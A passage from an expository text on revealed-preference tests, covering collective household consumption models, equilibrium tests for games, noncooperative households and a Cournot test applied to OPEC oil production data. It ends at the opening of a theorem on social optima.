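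| | Spent on Clara | Cost of her other part | Spent on Dan | Cost of his other part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Prices (2, 1) | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Clara reveals a preference for two apples over one, and Dan for two loaves over one. Neither reveals the opposite.

The amount spent on each member is that member's income share, and the sharing rule is how the couple divides its spending between them. Cherchye and colleagues note that income shares, unlike Pareto weights, do not depend on the units of utility. With logarithmic utilities, the first purchase required weights of 1 and 4. Another solution of the Afriat inequalities gives weights of 1 and 2 for the same purchase and division, but the income shares are 1 and 4 in both cases.

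### What it helps to know about the members

A couple always passes this test on two observations if the analyst has no information about who consumed what. The analyst can suppose that Clara consumed everything the first time and Dan everything the second time, so neither has two purchases that could conflict. On these two budgets, the test of one consumer had a 1/9 chance of rejecting random choices, while the test of a couple never rejects them.

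A couple with a longer record also passes if an analyst can sort its purchases into two sets that each satisfy GARP, because Clara could have consumed everything in one set and Dan everything in the other. A group with at least as many members as observations always passes.

Information about individuals can restore the test's power. If a survey records how much of a good a particular member consumed, economists call that amount an assignable quantity. Suppose the analyst learns that Clara and Dan each consumed half of everything. Then each had half an apple and one loaf at the first prices, and one apple and half a loaf at the second. At each set of prices, each member's bundle cost 2.5, while the bundle they consumed at the other prices would have cost only 2. Both members violate GARP, so the data reject the collective model.

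Partial information may not be enough. Suppose the analyst knows that Clara and Dan shared the bread equally but not who ate the apples. Clara might have eaten no apples the first time and two the second, which gives her (0, 1) and then (2, 0.5). At the first prices, her bundle cost 2 and (2, 0.5) would have cost 3, so she reveals no preference for (0, 1) over (2, 0.5) and satisfies GARP. Dan gets (1, 1) and then (0, 0.5), and he also satisfies GARP.

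Even with full information about private consumption, the test can't show whether the members are selfish. Chiappori showed in 1992 that if each member cares about the other's utility as well as their own, any outcome that is efficient for them would also be efficient if they had the same tastes but were selfish. Cherchye and colleagues conclude that the same test applies to both cases.

### The test as a mixed-integer program

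A couple could divide its purchases in infinitely many ways, so the analyst can't check them one by one. The analyst also can't directly solve the Afriat inequalities for each member, because they multiply that member's unknown quantities by unknown multipliers, which makes them nonlinear.

Cherchye and colleagues avoid this by writing GARP itself as linear conditions with some yes-or-no variables. The result is a mixed-integer linear program, which standard software can solve. For member m, let zₛₜᵐ equal 1 if the member's part in observation s is revealed preferred to their part in observation t. The total purchase is xₜ, total spending is yₜ, the member's income share is yₜᵐ, and aₜᵐ lists any quantities the analyst already knows the member consumed. The data pass if non-negative quantities and yes-or-no variables exist that satisfy the following conditions for every member and all observations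 r, s and t:

1. Σₘ xₜᵐ = xₜ. The members' parts add up to the total purchase.
2. xₜᵐ ≥ aₜᵐ. Each member gets at least the quantities known to be theirs.
3. yₜᵐ = pₜ·xₜᵐ. A member's income share is the cost of their part.
4. yₛᵐ − pₛ·xₜᵐ < yₛzₛₜᵐ. If the member's part in t was affordable with their income share in s, the left side is zero or positive, so zₛₜᵐ must be 1.
5. zₛᵣᵐ + zᵣₜᵐ ≤ 1 + zₛₜᵐ. If s is preferred to r and r to t, then s is preferred to t.
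6. yₜᵐ − pₜ·xₛᵐ ≤ yₜ(1 − zₛₜᵐ). If s is preferred to t, the member's part in s must have cost at least their income share in t. If not, the condition has no effect.

In the two-observation data set, Clara has z₂₁ = 1 and z₁₂ = 0, and Dan has the reverse. Condition 4 forces Clara's z₂₁ to be 1 because her second income share, 4, exceeds the cost of her first part, 2. Condition 6 then requires her first income share, 1, to be at most the 2 that her second part would have cost at the first prices.

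When entering the program into a computer, Cherchye and colleagues replace the strict inequality in condition 4 with ≤ and add a very small number to the left side. The yₛ on the right side also has to be slightly larger than the couple's spending, because otherwise the condition rules out divisions in which one member consumes everything in one observation and nothing in another.

The program is larger than a GARP check but still manageable for a typical household. A couple with eight observations needs 128 yes-or-no variables.

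### Public goods and personalized prices

Some goods can't be divided between group members. When Clara and Dan heat their living room, both enjoy all the heat. Economists call such goods public, even when only one household uses them. An observer then knows how much heat each person consumed, but not what it is worth to each of them.

Suppose an hour of heating costs 3. If Clara would pay 2 for another hour and Dan would pay 1.50, the couple should buy more, because the hour is worth more to them together than it costs. If they would pay only 2.50 between them, they should buy less. In an efficient household, the amounts the members would pay for a little more add up to the market price. Economists call these amounts personalized prices, or Lindahl prices after Erik Lindahl.

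To test a household in which every good is public, the analyst looks for personalized prices Pₜᵐ that add up to the market prices pₜ and let each member satisfy GARP. Each member consumes the whole purchase xₜ, which costs member m Pₜᵐ·xₜ. In the program, personalized prices replace market prices, and total purchases replace individual quantities. The conditions in both versions of the program are linear because either the prices or the quantities are known.

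The two-observation data set also passes if apples and loaves are public goods. Suppose Clara's personalized prices are the full price for apples and zero for loaves, and Dan's are zero for apples and the full price for loaves. Clara then pays 1 at the first prices, when the other purchase would have cost her 2, and 4 at the second prices, when the other purchase would also have cost her 2. Her numbers and Dan's are the same as in the table above.

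*The revealed preference approach to collective consumption behavior* (Cherchye, de Rock and Vermeulen, 2011) combines private and public goods in one program. The analyst has to decide in advance which goods are private and which are public. Rent might be public and clothing private, for example. A car used for both family trips and commuting fits neither category, and treating it as part private and part public makes the problem nonlinear again.

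### Externalities and the general test

The general collective model lets any good be private, public or a mixture. One member's private consumption can also benefit the other, as when Dan enjoys seeing Clara in a new coat. The model does not cover consumption that harms the other member, such as smoking indoors. Because the quantities and personalized prices are unknown, Cherchye and colleagues derived a necessary condition that uses only the household's total purchases.

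The condition holds if the analyst can assign preferences over those totals to the members without contradiction. If the couple bought A when it could have bought B, at least one member must prefer A to B. If Clara prefers B, then Dan must prefer A, since otherwise B would have suited both of them. Suppose Clara prefers A to C and Dan prefers B to C. An efficient couple would not buy C when A and B together cost less, because buying A and B would satisfy both members and leave money over.

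Data that fail this condition rule out the general model, but data that pass it may still not fit any concave utility functions. If the members' preferences need not be convex, the condition is sufficient as well as necessary.

The condition is also much harder to check than GARP. Each time the couple could have afforded a different purchase, the analyst has to consider three possibilities: Clara preferred the actual purchase, Dan did, or both did. Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2009), in *Opening the Black Box of Intrahousehold Decision Making*, calculate that T observations give up to 3 to the power of T² combinations to check, or about 3.4 × 10³⁰ for eight observations. Checking the condition is NP-hard, as is computing the Houtman–Maks index.

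In practice, checking GARP first removes most of the work, because only observations involved in a GARP violation can contribute to a failure of the collective condition. Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues (2008) wrote the general test as an integer program in *Nonparametric tests of collectively rational consumption behavior*, and Talla Nobibon, Cherchye and colleagues developed algorithms for large data sets.

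### A record that no couple can explain

Without assignable quantities, rejecting the general model for a couple requires at least three goods and three observations. Suppose Clara and Dan buy one apple on the first day, one loaf on the second and one cheese on the third. Each day, the food they buy costs 3 and the other two cost 1 each.

Assume first that the goods are private. Each day, either Clara or Dan must have eaten at least half of the food. Since there are three days and only two people, one of them did so on at least two days. Suppose Clara ate at least half of the apple and at least half of the loaf. On the first day, her part of the apple cost at least 1.50, while a whole loaf would have cost only 1, so her choice reveals that she strictly prefers her part of the apple to her part of the loaf. On the second day, the prices were reversed, so her choice reveals the opposite preference.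 The same contradiction arises whichever person and days we choose, so no division lets both members satisfy GARP.

The contradiction remains if the goods are public or there are externalities. On each day, one member must still have paid at least half of the total cost of 3 at personalized prices. Any other day's purchases would have cost that member at most 1, because a personalized price can't exceed the market price. The same person again pays at least half the cost on two days, which leads to the same contradiction.

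The purchases are consistent with a household of three people, because if each person eats all the food on a different day, none of them reveals conflicting preferences.

The rejection depends on the price of the chosen food. If it cost 1.90 instead of 3, the couple would pass. Clara could eat the whole apple, half the loaf and none of the cheese, leaving the rest to Dan. On the second day, her half loaf would cost 0.95 and a whole apple would cost 1, so she would not reveal a preference for the bread over the apple. Dan's half loaf would likewise reveal no preference for the bread over the cheese. At a price of 2 or more, every division of the food would fail.

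The example extends to larger groups. Ruling out ten members requires eleven goods and eleven days, with the chosen good more than ten times as expensive as each of the others. Some member then accounts for at least a tenth of the cost on two different days, and that tenth exceeds the price of each other good. This rejection requires longer records and larger price differences as the group grows.

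### Russian singles and couples

Cherchye and colleagues tested the general model with the Russia Longitudinal Monitoring Survey, which revisited the same homes over many years. Their sample consisted of 108 single people and 148 couples without children, all employed. Each household had eight observations between 1994 and 2003, covering 21 categories of goods from bread to rent. The researchers tested each household separately, so they didn't have to assume that different people had the same tastes.

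All 108 singles satisfied GARP, but 31 of the 148 couples (21%) did not. All the couples satisfied the general collective condition. These results agree with earlier work on Canadian surveys, in which Browning and Chiappori assumed a particular mathematical form for demand. Browning and Chiappori rejected the one-consumer model for couples but not for singles, and could not reject the collective model for couples.

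The contrast between singles and couples is stronger evidence than the singles' results alone. With 21 goods and only eight observations, GARP is probably easy to pass, so the fact that all the singles passed shows little. But singles and couples in the Russian data were tested on the same goods over the same period, so low power does not explain why only couples failed.

All 148 couples passed the collective test, but this result is much less informative. The 117 couples who satisfied GARP passed automatically, because a couple with fixed weights is a special case of the collective model. For 21 of the other 31 couples, the GARP violations involved only two observations, and two observations can never reject the general model for a couple. Given the GARP results, the test could therefore have rejected at most ten couples.

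The timing of the GARP violations still suggests a one-time change in some couples. For seven of the couples, the first two observations satisfied GARP, and so did the last six, but all eight together did not. Cherchye and colleagues attribute such patterns to a shift in bargaining power, although a one-time change in tastes could produce the same pattern. They use the singles' results to argue that tastes were stable, but if GARP is easy to pass, singles whose tastes changed might have passed too.

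Since the general model might be too permissive, the researchers also tested versions that limit how the couple divides its income, and could not reject a large class of them. In *Collective Household Consumption Behavior*, a later survey of the field, Cherchye, De Rock and Vermeulen (2010) applied three more restrictive models to Russian couples. One treated all goods as private, one treated all as public, and one had some of each. Most couples' data were consistent with all three. Adding assignable quantities made the tests significantly more powerful.

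All of these models assume that couples cooperate, while models in which members decide separately need the tests for games in the next section.

### Estimating who gets what

If a couple passes, the same program that checks whether a solution exists can also find the smallest and largest income shares that Clara could have had in each observation. In the two-observation data set, her share could be anything from zero to the whole budget, because either member could have consumed everything on either occasion.

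Other data can give much tighter bounds, even without assignable quantities. The table below is based on an example by Cherchye and colleagues, in which a couple buys one item each day.

| | Apple | Loaf | Cheese | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 1 price | 1.10 | 1 | 0.05 | One apple |
| Day 2 price | 1 | 1.10 | 0.05 | One loaf |
| Day 3 price | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1 | One cheese |

If all goods are private, one member must have eaten at least 95% of the apple and the other at least 95% of the loaf. Each must have eaten between 45% and 55% of the cheese.

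Suppose Clara ate the apple. On day 1, she could have had a whole cheese for a small fraction of what her apple cost, so she prefers the apple to her part of the cheese. If she had eaten more than 55% of the cheese on day 3, the cost of her part would have covered a whole apple, and she would have revealed the opposite preference. The same argument for Dan and the loaf limits his part to 55%, which leaves at least 45% for Clara.

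The data can't show which of them ate the apple, because swapping their names gives an equally good solution. Assuming that Clara ate more of the apple than Dan is enough to determine who ate it. Economists can impose other assumptions in the same way, for example that neither member ever gets less than a fifth of the budget. If the program then has no solution, the assumption is inconsistent with the data.

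The bounds also support conclusions about individual welfare. Cherchye, Cosaert and colleagues (2018) estimate money metric welfare, the amount of money each member would need at given prices to be as well off as they are. Such measures can help evaluate a benefit paid to one member of a couple, which the one-consumer model can't do because it assumes that only the household's total income matters.

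The analyst can also learn about how couples divide their spending by considering whom each person could have married instead. Freer and Surana (2023), in *Marital Stability With Committed Couples*, take a man from one couple and a woman from another and ask what they could afford together. If their joint income would more than cover what each currently consumes, both could gain by leaving their partners for each other. The analyst can therefore rule out any division of spending that would allow this. The method can work with a single observation of each couple, but the analyst must know the prices and incomes that potential couples would face.

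The method is less informative when divorce requires both partners' consent, since someone who wants to leave may not be able to. Freer and Surana prove that if private goods cost the same for every potential couple, the method can't identify how these committed couples divide their resources. In simulations based on Dutch households, price differences between potential couples were enough to produce useful bounds on that division when departing partners could compensate the people they left.

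### Children

Children's welfare is a public good for parents who both care about it, but it has no market price and analysts cannot observe its quantity. *Production Heterogeneity in Collective Labor Supply Models with Children* (Gauthier 2024) models parents as producing it with their own time and with money spent on the children. Efficient parents choose these inputs as a profit-maximizing firm would if it sold children's welfare at a price equal to the sum of the parents' personalized prices. This adds a condition on production to the requirement that each parent satisfy GARP.

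Earlier studies usually assumed that doubling every input would double children's welfare. Using a panel of Dutch couples, Gauthier estimates that it would raise welfare by only about 35% on average. Time with children also had less effect in households that did not own their home, by about 11% for fathers and 7% for mothers. These estimates come from the parents' choices rather than from measurements of the children, so they could be wrong if parents misjudge what is good for their children.

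### Do people keep their tastes when they become a couple?

A record of Clara's purchases from before she lived with Dan could serve as an extra observation in which every quantity is assignable to her, because the analyst would know that she consumed everything herself. But this works only if living with Dan didn't change her preferences.

*It's complicated* tests this assumption without observing the same person both single and in a couple. The method compares a couple with a single man and a single woman to check whether the couple's purchases would fit the collective model if the partners had the preferences that the two single people revealed. One mismatch is only weak evidence against the assumption, since people's tastes differ. But if preferences are stable across the population, the purchases of couples, single men and single women must be consistent with some way of matching each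 partner to a single person with the same preferences.

The study rejects stable preferences in Dutch, Russian and Spanish household panels. The test allows people with certain tastes to be more likely to marry, but it assumes that people choose partners for their characteristics rather than their identity, and it restricts how preferences can be related across individuals. If these assumptions hold, economists can't safely use single people's purchases to infer what their counterparts in couples want. The tests of Russian couples above used only each couple's own purchases, so they did not depend on preferences staying the same when people form a couple.

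## Testing equilibrium behaviour in games

The tests of couples assumed that the members cooperate. When people decide separately, economists usually expect a Nash equilibrium, in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Ray and Zhou (2000) point out in *Game Theory via Revealed Preferences* that if the players do something else, either they aren't following the theory or the economist has misjudged what they want, and it is often unclear which. A revealed preference test avoids this problem by treating the players' preferences as unknown and checking whether any preferences would make the observed play an equilibrium.

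One play of one game can never fail a test of equilibrium behaviour, because each player may have preferred the outcome to any other they could have reached by changing only their own action. The analyst therefore has to observe the same players in several situations.

### Taking options away

Suppose that Ana and Ben share a garden and can each work one or two hours a week. In some weeks, other commitments leave one or both of them with only one option. This gives nine versions of the game. In four of them neither person has a choice, in four only one person does, and in one both do.

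Sprumont (2000), in *On the testable implications of collective choice theories*, found when preferences exist that make the observed choices in every version exactly its Nash equilibria. Lee (2011), in *The Testable Implications of Zero-sum Games*, gives the conditions as follows:

- Persistence under contraction: if the players choose an outcome in a larger game, they also choose it in any smaller game that still contains it. If only one player has a choice and an outcome chosen in the larger game remains available, that player also chooses nothing in the smaller game that they passed over in the larger one.
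- Persistence under expansion: if the players choose an outcome in each of two games, they also choose it in the game that combines the options of both.

Suppose Ana and Ben each work two hours when both are free to choose, but Ana works only one hour in weeks when Ben has to work two. This violates persistence under contraction, because two hours each can't be an equilibrium if Ana prefers to work one hour when Ben works two.

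Lee also shows how to test for pure conflict, where the players' interests are directly opposed. Suppose each person matches the other's hours when only one of them can choose. When both can choose, the analyst sees them work one hour each in some weeks and two hours each in others. These choices are the equilibria of a game in which both people like to match. In a game of pure conflict, if both of these outcomes were equilibria, the two unequal combinations would be equilibria too. The observed choices don't include those combinations, so the analyst can rule out pure conflict without knowing either person's payoffs.

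### Equilibrium choices that also look efficient

With the utilities from the first section, Ana and Ben each work one hour whenever they can, although both would be better off if they each worked two. An analyst who sees only the hours can't discover this, because the same choices fit a pair who both dislike any work in the garden, whoever does it. For that pair, the observed outcome is the only Pareto optimal one in each of the nine versions.

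Sprumont proves that when two players choose one outcome in each version of a game, any choices that fit Nash equilibrium also fit Pareto optimality under some preferences. Such data therefore can't show that an equilibrium is inefficient.

Data that pass the Pareto test can still fail the Nash test. Suppose Ana and Ben match each other's hours when only one of them can choose, but always work two hours each when both can. They might both rank two hours each first, one hour each second and unequal hours last, which would make every choice the only Pareto optimum. But any preferences that explain the matching also make one hour each an equilibrium when both can choose, and they never choose it then. The data therefore fail the Nash test, which requires the observed choices to include every equilibrium.

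An analyst might reasonably relax this requirement, since people can only do one thing at a time, but doing so makes Pareto optimality untestable. Sprumont shows that every record passes if the observed choices only have to be among the Pareto optima. The analyst can always assume that two players have exactly opposite preferences. Any change that helps one then hurts the other, so every outcome is Pareto optimal. Demuynck (2014), in *The computational complexity of rationalizing Pareto optimal choice behavior*, finds that the test can reject again if the analyst has additional information about preferences, but that it is then NP-hard.

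Sprumont's Nash test also needs a lot of data. If Ana and Ben had ten options each, the analyst would have to observe more than a million versions of the game. Galambos (2011), in *The Complexity of Nash Rationalizability*, shows that far fewer are enough if, for every outcome in an observed game, the analyst also sees what each player would choose with everyone else's action fixed. A condition much like the strong axiom then determines whether the observed play is consistent with Nash equilibrium, and a computer can check it quickly.

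Without those extra observations, the test is NP-hard even with two players. If the players did not choose an outcome, someone would have deviated from it, but an observer cannot tell who or how. If Ana and Ben have three options each, Ana might have preferred to switch to either of her other two, or Ben to either of his, so each unchosen outcome has four possible explanations.

### Games played in turns

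Ray and Zhou study games in which players move one after another and see all earlier moves. Suppose Ana decides whether to stay at home or visit Ben, and if she visits, Ben serves tea or coffee. The analyst observes which outcome occurs when all three are available and when only two are, for each pair. The table shows three possible records.

| Available outcomes | Record A | Record B | Record C |
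|---|---|---|---|
| Home, tea, coffee | Home | Home | Home |
| Tea, coffee | Tea | Tea | Tea |
| Home, tea | Tea | Tea | Home |
| Home, coffee | Home | Coffee | Coffee |

Ray and Zhou test for subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan is best from every point in the game, including points that play never reaches. They prove that observed outcomes are consistent with this equilibrium if and only if three conditions hold. First, no player's choices between pairs of outcomes may form a cycle. Second, if play passes through a point, starting the game there must lead to the same outcome. Third, each player who moves must prefer the observed outcome to whatever would have followed a different move.

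Record A violates the last condition. Ben serves tea when he has the choice, and Ana prefers tea to staying at home, so she should have visited. But her choice fits a Nash equilibrium in which Ben plans to serve coffee. Ana's best response is then to stay at home, and since she never arrives, the plan does not make Ben worse off. *Observable Implications of Nash and Subgame-Perfect Behavior in Extensive Games* (Ray and Snyder, 2003) developed separate tests that distinguish such cases from play that fits neither Nash nor subgame-perfect equilibrium. Record B fits neither, because Ana prefers visiting to staying at home whichever drink Ben serves.

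Record C passes both tests. Ana expects tea and prefers to stay at home. The choices would form a cycle if one person had made them all, with home chosen over tea, tea over coffee and coffee over home. With two people there is no contradiction, because Ben is the one who prefers tea to coffee.

Even a complete record leaves out preferences that matter for efficiency. Ben never chooses between a visit and no visit, so the analyst can't learn whether he wants Ana to come. In record C, Ana prefers coffee to staying at home. If Ben would rather serve coffee than have no visitor, both would be better off if she visited and he served coffee, but no observation of this game could reveal whether he has that preference.

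Ray and Zhou's test requires the analyst to know the order of moves and to see what happens with every possible set of available outcomes. They note that with fewer observations, the three conditions are still necessary but may not be sufficient.

### When other players determine the budget

In some games, players affect one another only by changing what each can obtain. Forges and Minelli apply their theorem to markets like this, where the amounts of goods that traders bring determine the prices.

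Suppose Ana has twelve apples, and the other traders bring six apples and twelve loaves to a market where people trade apples for loaves. If Ana brings *a* apples, the twelve loaves are divided equally among the apples on offer, so she receives 12*a*/(6 + *a*) loaves.

| Apples Ana brings | Apples she keeps | Loaves she receives | Loaves at a fixed price of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
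| 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 12 | 0 | 8 | 12 |

If she brings six apples, each one buys one loaf. But every extra apple she brings reduces the amount of bread each apple buys, so her budget is nonlinear. The analyst can calculate it from the rules of the market and what the other traders brought.

In a Nash equilibrium, every trader chooses the best bundle in their own budget. Forges and Minelli therefore show that the observed trades fit Nash equilibrium exactly when each trader individually satisfies GARP on these nonlinear budgets. Unlike Sprumont's test, their test works with any finite number of observations, but the analyst needs to know what each trader consumed.

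The same data can show whether a trader recognizes their own influence on prices. The table's last column gives the budget of someone who believes the price is fixed. If Ana satisfies GARP on her true budgets but violates it on the fixed-price ones, Forges and Minelli would take this as evidence that she is rational and aware of her market power.

### When people care about what others consume

Testing each trader separately works only if traders care solely about their own consumption. Suppose Ana's utility also depends on what Ben buys. If Ana makes the purchases in the two-observation data set, her choices alone violate GARP. But if Ben's purchases changed between the two observations, her tastes may have changed with them. Unless the analyst restricts how one person's consumption affects another's tastes, Ana can fail the test only if Ben consumes the same bundle in more than one observation.

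Rahul Deb's 2009 work on consumption with externalities gets testable restrictions from potential games. In these games, a single function, called the potential, tracks everyone's incentives. Whenever one player changes their action, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's utility. The garden game from the first section has the potential

2(a + b) − a² − b²,

where a and b are Ana's and Ben's hours. It is highest when each works one hour, which is the Nash equilibrium. The sum of their utilities is highest at two hours each, so maximizing a potential is not the same as maximizing welfare.

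If the potential is smooth and concave, an equilibrium maximizes it over all combinations of actions available to the players. Suppose Ana and Ben each make both purchases in the two-observation data set. On each occasion, both could have bought their other bundle and had money left over, so their joint purchases on each occasion must have a higher potential than those on the other. This is impossible, so the data fail the test. If only Ana makes those purchases, while Ben buys one apple and one loaf and then three of each, the data pass because Ben could not have afforded his second bundle the first time.

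Concavity is essential here because a potential with two peaks could make both pairs of purchases equilibria, where each person's choice is best given what the other bought.

### Couples who pay separately

*Engel curves of noncooperative households* describes an alternative to the efficient household model. In this alternative, household members play a game in which each decides how much to contribute to public goods such as heating. Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock developed revealed preference tests for such households in 2011.

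In an efficient household, the amounts that members would pay for another hour of heating, their personalized prices, add up to the market price. If they contribute separately, each compares the market price only with their own benefit. Contributors keep paying until another hour is worth its market price to them, and the others value it at no more than that. The largest personalized price, rather than their sum, therefore equals the market price. If Clara and Dan both contribute, another hour is worth twice its market price to them together, so they heat their home too little.

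A couple can pass the efficient test and fail this one, or the reverse. Suppose first that the analyst knows what Clara and Dan each ate.

| | Prices of an apple and a loaf | Each person's food | Price of heating | Hours of heating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First week | (1, 2) | 1 apple, 2 loaves | 1.50 | 1 |
| Second week | (2, 1) | 2 apples, 1 loaf | 1.50 | 2 |

In the second week, the first week's food and heating would have cost less, so both people prefer what they had in the second week. In the first week, switching to the second week's food would have saved them 1 each, a total of 2, and another hour of heating cost only 1.50. They could both have been better off, so the data reject the efficient model. But neither could have paid for the extra hour alone with a saving of 1. The data fit the model in which each person contributes separately, with another hour worth exactly 1.50 to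 each.

Now suppose there is only one kind of food, which costs 1 a unit. In the first week, Clara and Dan eat four units each and buy two hours of heating at 1.50 an hour. In the second week, they eat five units each and buy one hour at 0.50. An efficient couple could make these choices if each person valued another hour of heating at 0.75 in the first week and 0.25 in the second.

Separate contributions can't explain these choices. If Clara paid for the last hour in the first week, she gave up 1.5 units of food for it, so she preferred four units and two hours to five units and one hour. In the second week she could have bought another hour for half a unit of food and didn't, which reveals the opposite preference. The same argument applies if Dan paid for the hour. If they shared the cost, it applies to either of them as long as their utility functions are concave.

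### Firms that choose how much to produce

Firms' preferences are easier to guess than people's, because economists usually assume that firms want profit. In the Cournot model, several firms sell the same good and each chooses how much to produce. The price depends on their total output. In equilibrium, each firm's output maximizes its own profit given what the others produce.

Carvajal, Deb and colleagues (2013), in *Revealed Preference Tests of the Cournot Model*, test the model using only the market price and each firm's output. They assume that costs stay the same across observations, while demand can change in any way as long as a higher output never raises the price. Forges and Minelli's test doesn't apply directly, because an analyst who doesn't know demand can't tell what each firm could have earned by producing a different amount.

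An extra unit earns a firm the market price, but it also lowers the price of everything else the firm sells. At the best output, the gap between the price and the firm's marginal cost, which is the cost of one more unit, equals its output times the slope of the demand curve. All firms face the same demand curve, so dividing this gap by output must give the same number for every firm. With price Pₜ, outputs Qᵢₜ and marginal costs mᵢₜ, the common ratio condition is

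(Pₜ − m₁ₜ)/Q₁ₜ = (Pₜ − m₂ₜ)/Q₂ₜ = … ≥ 0.

This condition alone rules out almost nothing. Carvajal and colleagues prove that if no firm produces the same amount twice, any data fit the Cournot model for some choice of cost functions. They therefore add the common assumption that marginal cost never falls as output rises. This gives the co-monotone condition, which requires a firm's marginal cost to be no lower in observations where it produced more than in those where it produced less.

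Prices and outputs are known, so both conditions are linear in the marginal costs. The data fit the model exactly when some non-negative marginal costs satisfy both conditions, which a linear program can check. If such costs exist, the analyst can draw a straight demand curve through each observation with the common ratio as its slope, and every firm's output is then its best response.

An example by Carvajal and colleagues shows how data can fail.

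| Price | First firm's output | Second firm's output |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 100 |
| 4 | 60 | 110 |

At a price of 10, the first firm produces half as much as the second, so the gap between price and marginal cost must be half as large for the first firm. The second firm's gap is at most 10, since its marginal cost can't be negative. The first firm's gap is therefore at most 5, and its marginal cost is at least 5. At a price of 4, the first firm produces more, so its marginal cost is still at least 5. It would lose money on its last unit, so the data are inconsistent with the model.

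If the lower price had been 6, the data would have passed. Marginal costs of 5 and 0 at the higher price and 5.4 and 4.9 at the lower one satisfy both conditions.

Another procedure, like checking GARP, doesn't require solving a system of inequalities. It starts by setting every marginal cost equal to the price, its highest possible value, and then lowers these values until they satisfy both conditions or one becomes negative. In the example, both firms produce more at the lower price, so their marginal costs at the higher price can be at most 4. The common ratio condition then limits the second firm's marginal cost to −2, so the data fail the test. If the data fit the model, the procedure takes at most as many rounds as there are observations.

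The analyst can test some of the firms without data on the rest, because if all the firms are playing a Cournot equilibrium, so is any group of them. If demand strictly slopes downwards, data on outputs alone can be enough to reject Cournot equilibrium. Suppose one firm produces 20 while another produces 15, and later the first produces 15 while the second produces 16. In equilibrium, the firm that produces more must have the lower marginal cost, so the first firm initially has the lower marginal cost. It then cuts its output while the other expands, which can only preserve or widen its cost advantage. It should therefore still produce more than the second firm, but it produces less. The rejection would stand even if the firms' costs had changed, as long as the change came from a common shock, such as a rise in the price of an input that they all use equally.

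A follow-up paper, *A nonparametric analysis of multi-product oligopolies* (Carvajal, Deb and colleagues, 2014), extends these methods to firms that sell several goods and to Bertrand competition, in which firms choose prices instead of quantities.

### The oil market

Carvajal and colleagues applied the test to monthly oil production from January 1973 to April 2009. They covered twelve members of OPEC, through which major oil exporters coordinate production, and seven non-members. To limit the chance that costs had changed, they tested short periods separately. For each group size, they tested every possible combination of countries. Pairs of OPEC members over three-month periods gave 28,644 tests, of which 8,138 rejected the model. The table shows the percentage of tests that rejected it.

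| Countries in each test | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 OPEC members | 28% | 65% | 90% |
| 3 OPEC members | 54% | 89% | 99% |
| 6 OPEC members | 89% | 100% | 100% |
| 2 non-members | 44% | 83% | 96% |
| 3 non-members | 75% | 98% | 100% |
| 6 non-members | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The rejection percentages have to rise with more countries or longer periods, because any data that pass the test also pass when the analyst drops a country or a month. Even so, the results show that the test can reject real data, which wasn't obvious given how much freedom it allows in costs and demand.

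These rejections are weak evidence that OPEC acted as a cartel, because countries outside OPEC failed the test more often than its members. The model could be wrong for other reasons. A country that pumps less now because it expects higher prices later could fail without coordinating with anyone, and so could one whose costs changed during the period.

Errors in the production figures are another possible cause. Later work used the method of Aguiar and Kashaev, described earlier, to add measurement error in quantities to the Cournot test. It could then no longer reject Cournot behaviour at the 5% level.

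### Why joint profit maximization always passes

In the example that the Cournot test rejected, both firms produced less when the price was higher. A regulator might suspect that they had agreed to cut output. The rejection rules out one innocent explanation, Cournot competition, but the regulator can't test whether the firms were maximizing their joint profit, because any data fit perfect collusion, as Carvajal and colleagues prove.

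To see why, suppose both firms have a constant marginal cost of 1, which is below both observed prices. It then makes no difference to their joint profit how they divide production, so they act like a single monopolist with a marginal cost of 1. The analyst only has to find demand curves that make the observed totals, 150 and 170, the monopolist's best choices. These curves do so:

- When the price is 10: price = 19 − 0.06 × total output.
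- When the price is 4: price = 7 − (3/170) × total output.

On the first curve, one more unit adds 10 to revenue but lowers the price of the other 150 units by 0.06 each, a loss of 9. The net gain of 1 equals the marginal cost, so the monopolist stops there. The second curve works the same way, and the analyst can construct one for any other price and total. The analyst can therefore test for equilibrium in this market but not for the firms' joint optimum.

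Passing the Cournot test doesn't rule out weaker forms of collusion either. Economists sometimes measure how competitive a firm is by how much it expects total output to change when it produces one more unit, with higher numbers meaning less competition. A firm that takes the price as given expects 0, and a Cournot firm expects 1. If every firm expects 3 instead of 1, the analyst can explain the same data by making the demand curve a third as steep. The test therefore can't show how competitive the firms are, only whether they could all expect the same positive change. If the data fail the test, no shared positive number can explain them.

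Information about demand can separate these cases. In another example from Carvajal and colleagues, two firms each produce 5/3 at a price of 10, and the analyst knows that an extra unit would lower the price by at most 3. Under Cournot competition, the gap between price and marginal cost is then at most 3 × 5/3 = 5, so each firm's marginal cost is at least 5. Later the price is 4, and one of the firms produces 2. This contradicts the Cournot model, because the firm's marginal cost should still be at least 5, which is above the price. But if each firm expects total output to change by 3 when it changes its own output by 1, the gap can be three times as large and the contradiction disappears.

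## Testing for a social optimum when each agent has its own constraint

The firms' joint optimum was untestable because the analyst didn't know demand and could always suppose a demand curve that fitted. A test looks more feasible when the analyst knows exactly which actions each agent could have taken. Snow and Krishnamurthy propose one for this case, where each agent has its own constraint, such as a wireless transmitter's power limit. They test whether the agents' actions always maximized the sum of their utilities. The test allows externalities, since each agent's utility may depend on what all the others do.

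### Constraints and mixed strategies

In each observation t, agent i chooses a list of quantities x for which gₜⁱ(x) ≤ 0. The analyst knows the constraint function gₜⁱ, which is increasing and concave. Each observation is a separate game played once, so the agents can't reward or punish each other later.

Agents may randomize, each independently of the others. Agent i's mixed strategy in observation t is a probability distribution over actions, written μₜⁱ, and the analyst sees the whole distribution. To compare a strategy from observation s with the constraint from observation t, the analyst averages the constraint function over the actions in the strategy, written gₜⁱ(μₛⁱ). For example, suppose an agent tosses a fair coin to choose between (5, 0) and (1, 2), and the constraint from the other observation is 2x + y ≤ 5. The constraint function 2x + y − 5 equals 5 at the first action and −1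 at the second, so its average is 2.

Snow and Krishnamurthy assume that these distributions have densities, which spread probability over an area or volume. But in their proof, all the probability lies on the frontier, which has no area or volume. The theorem therefore makes sense only if it also covers distributions without densities, including those that put all the probability on a single action.

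### The theorem

Under a restriction on the constraints that we come to below, the theorem states that three conditions are equivalent:

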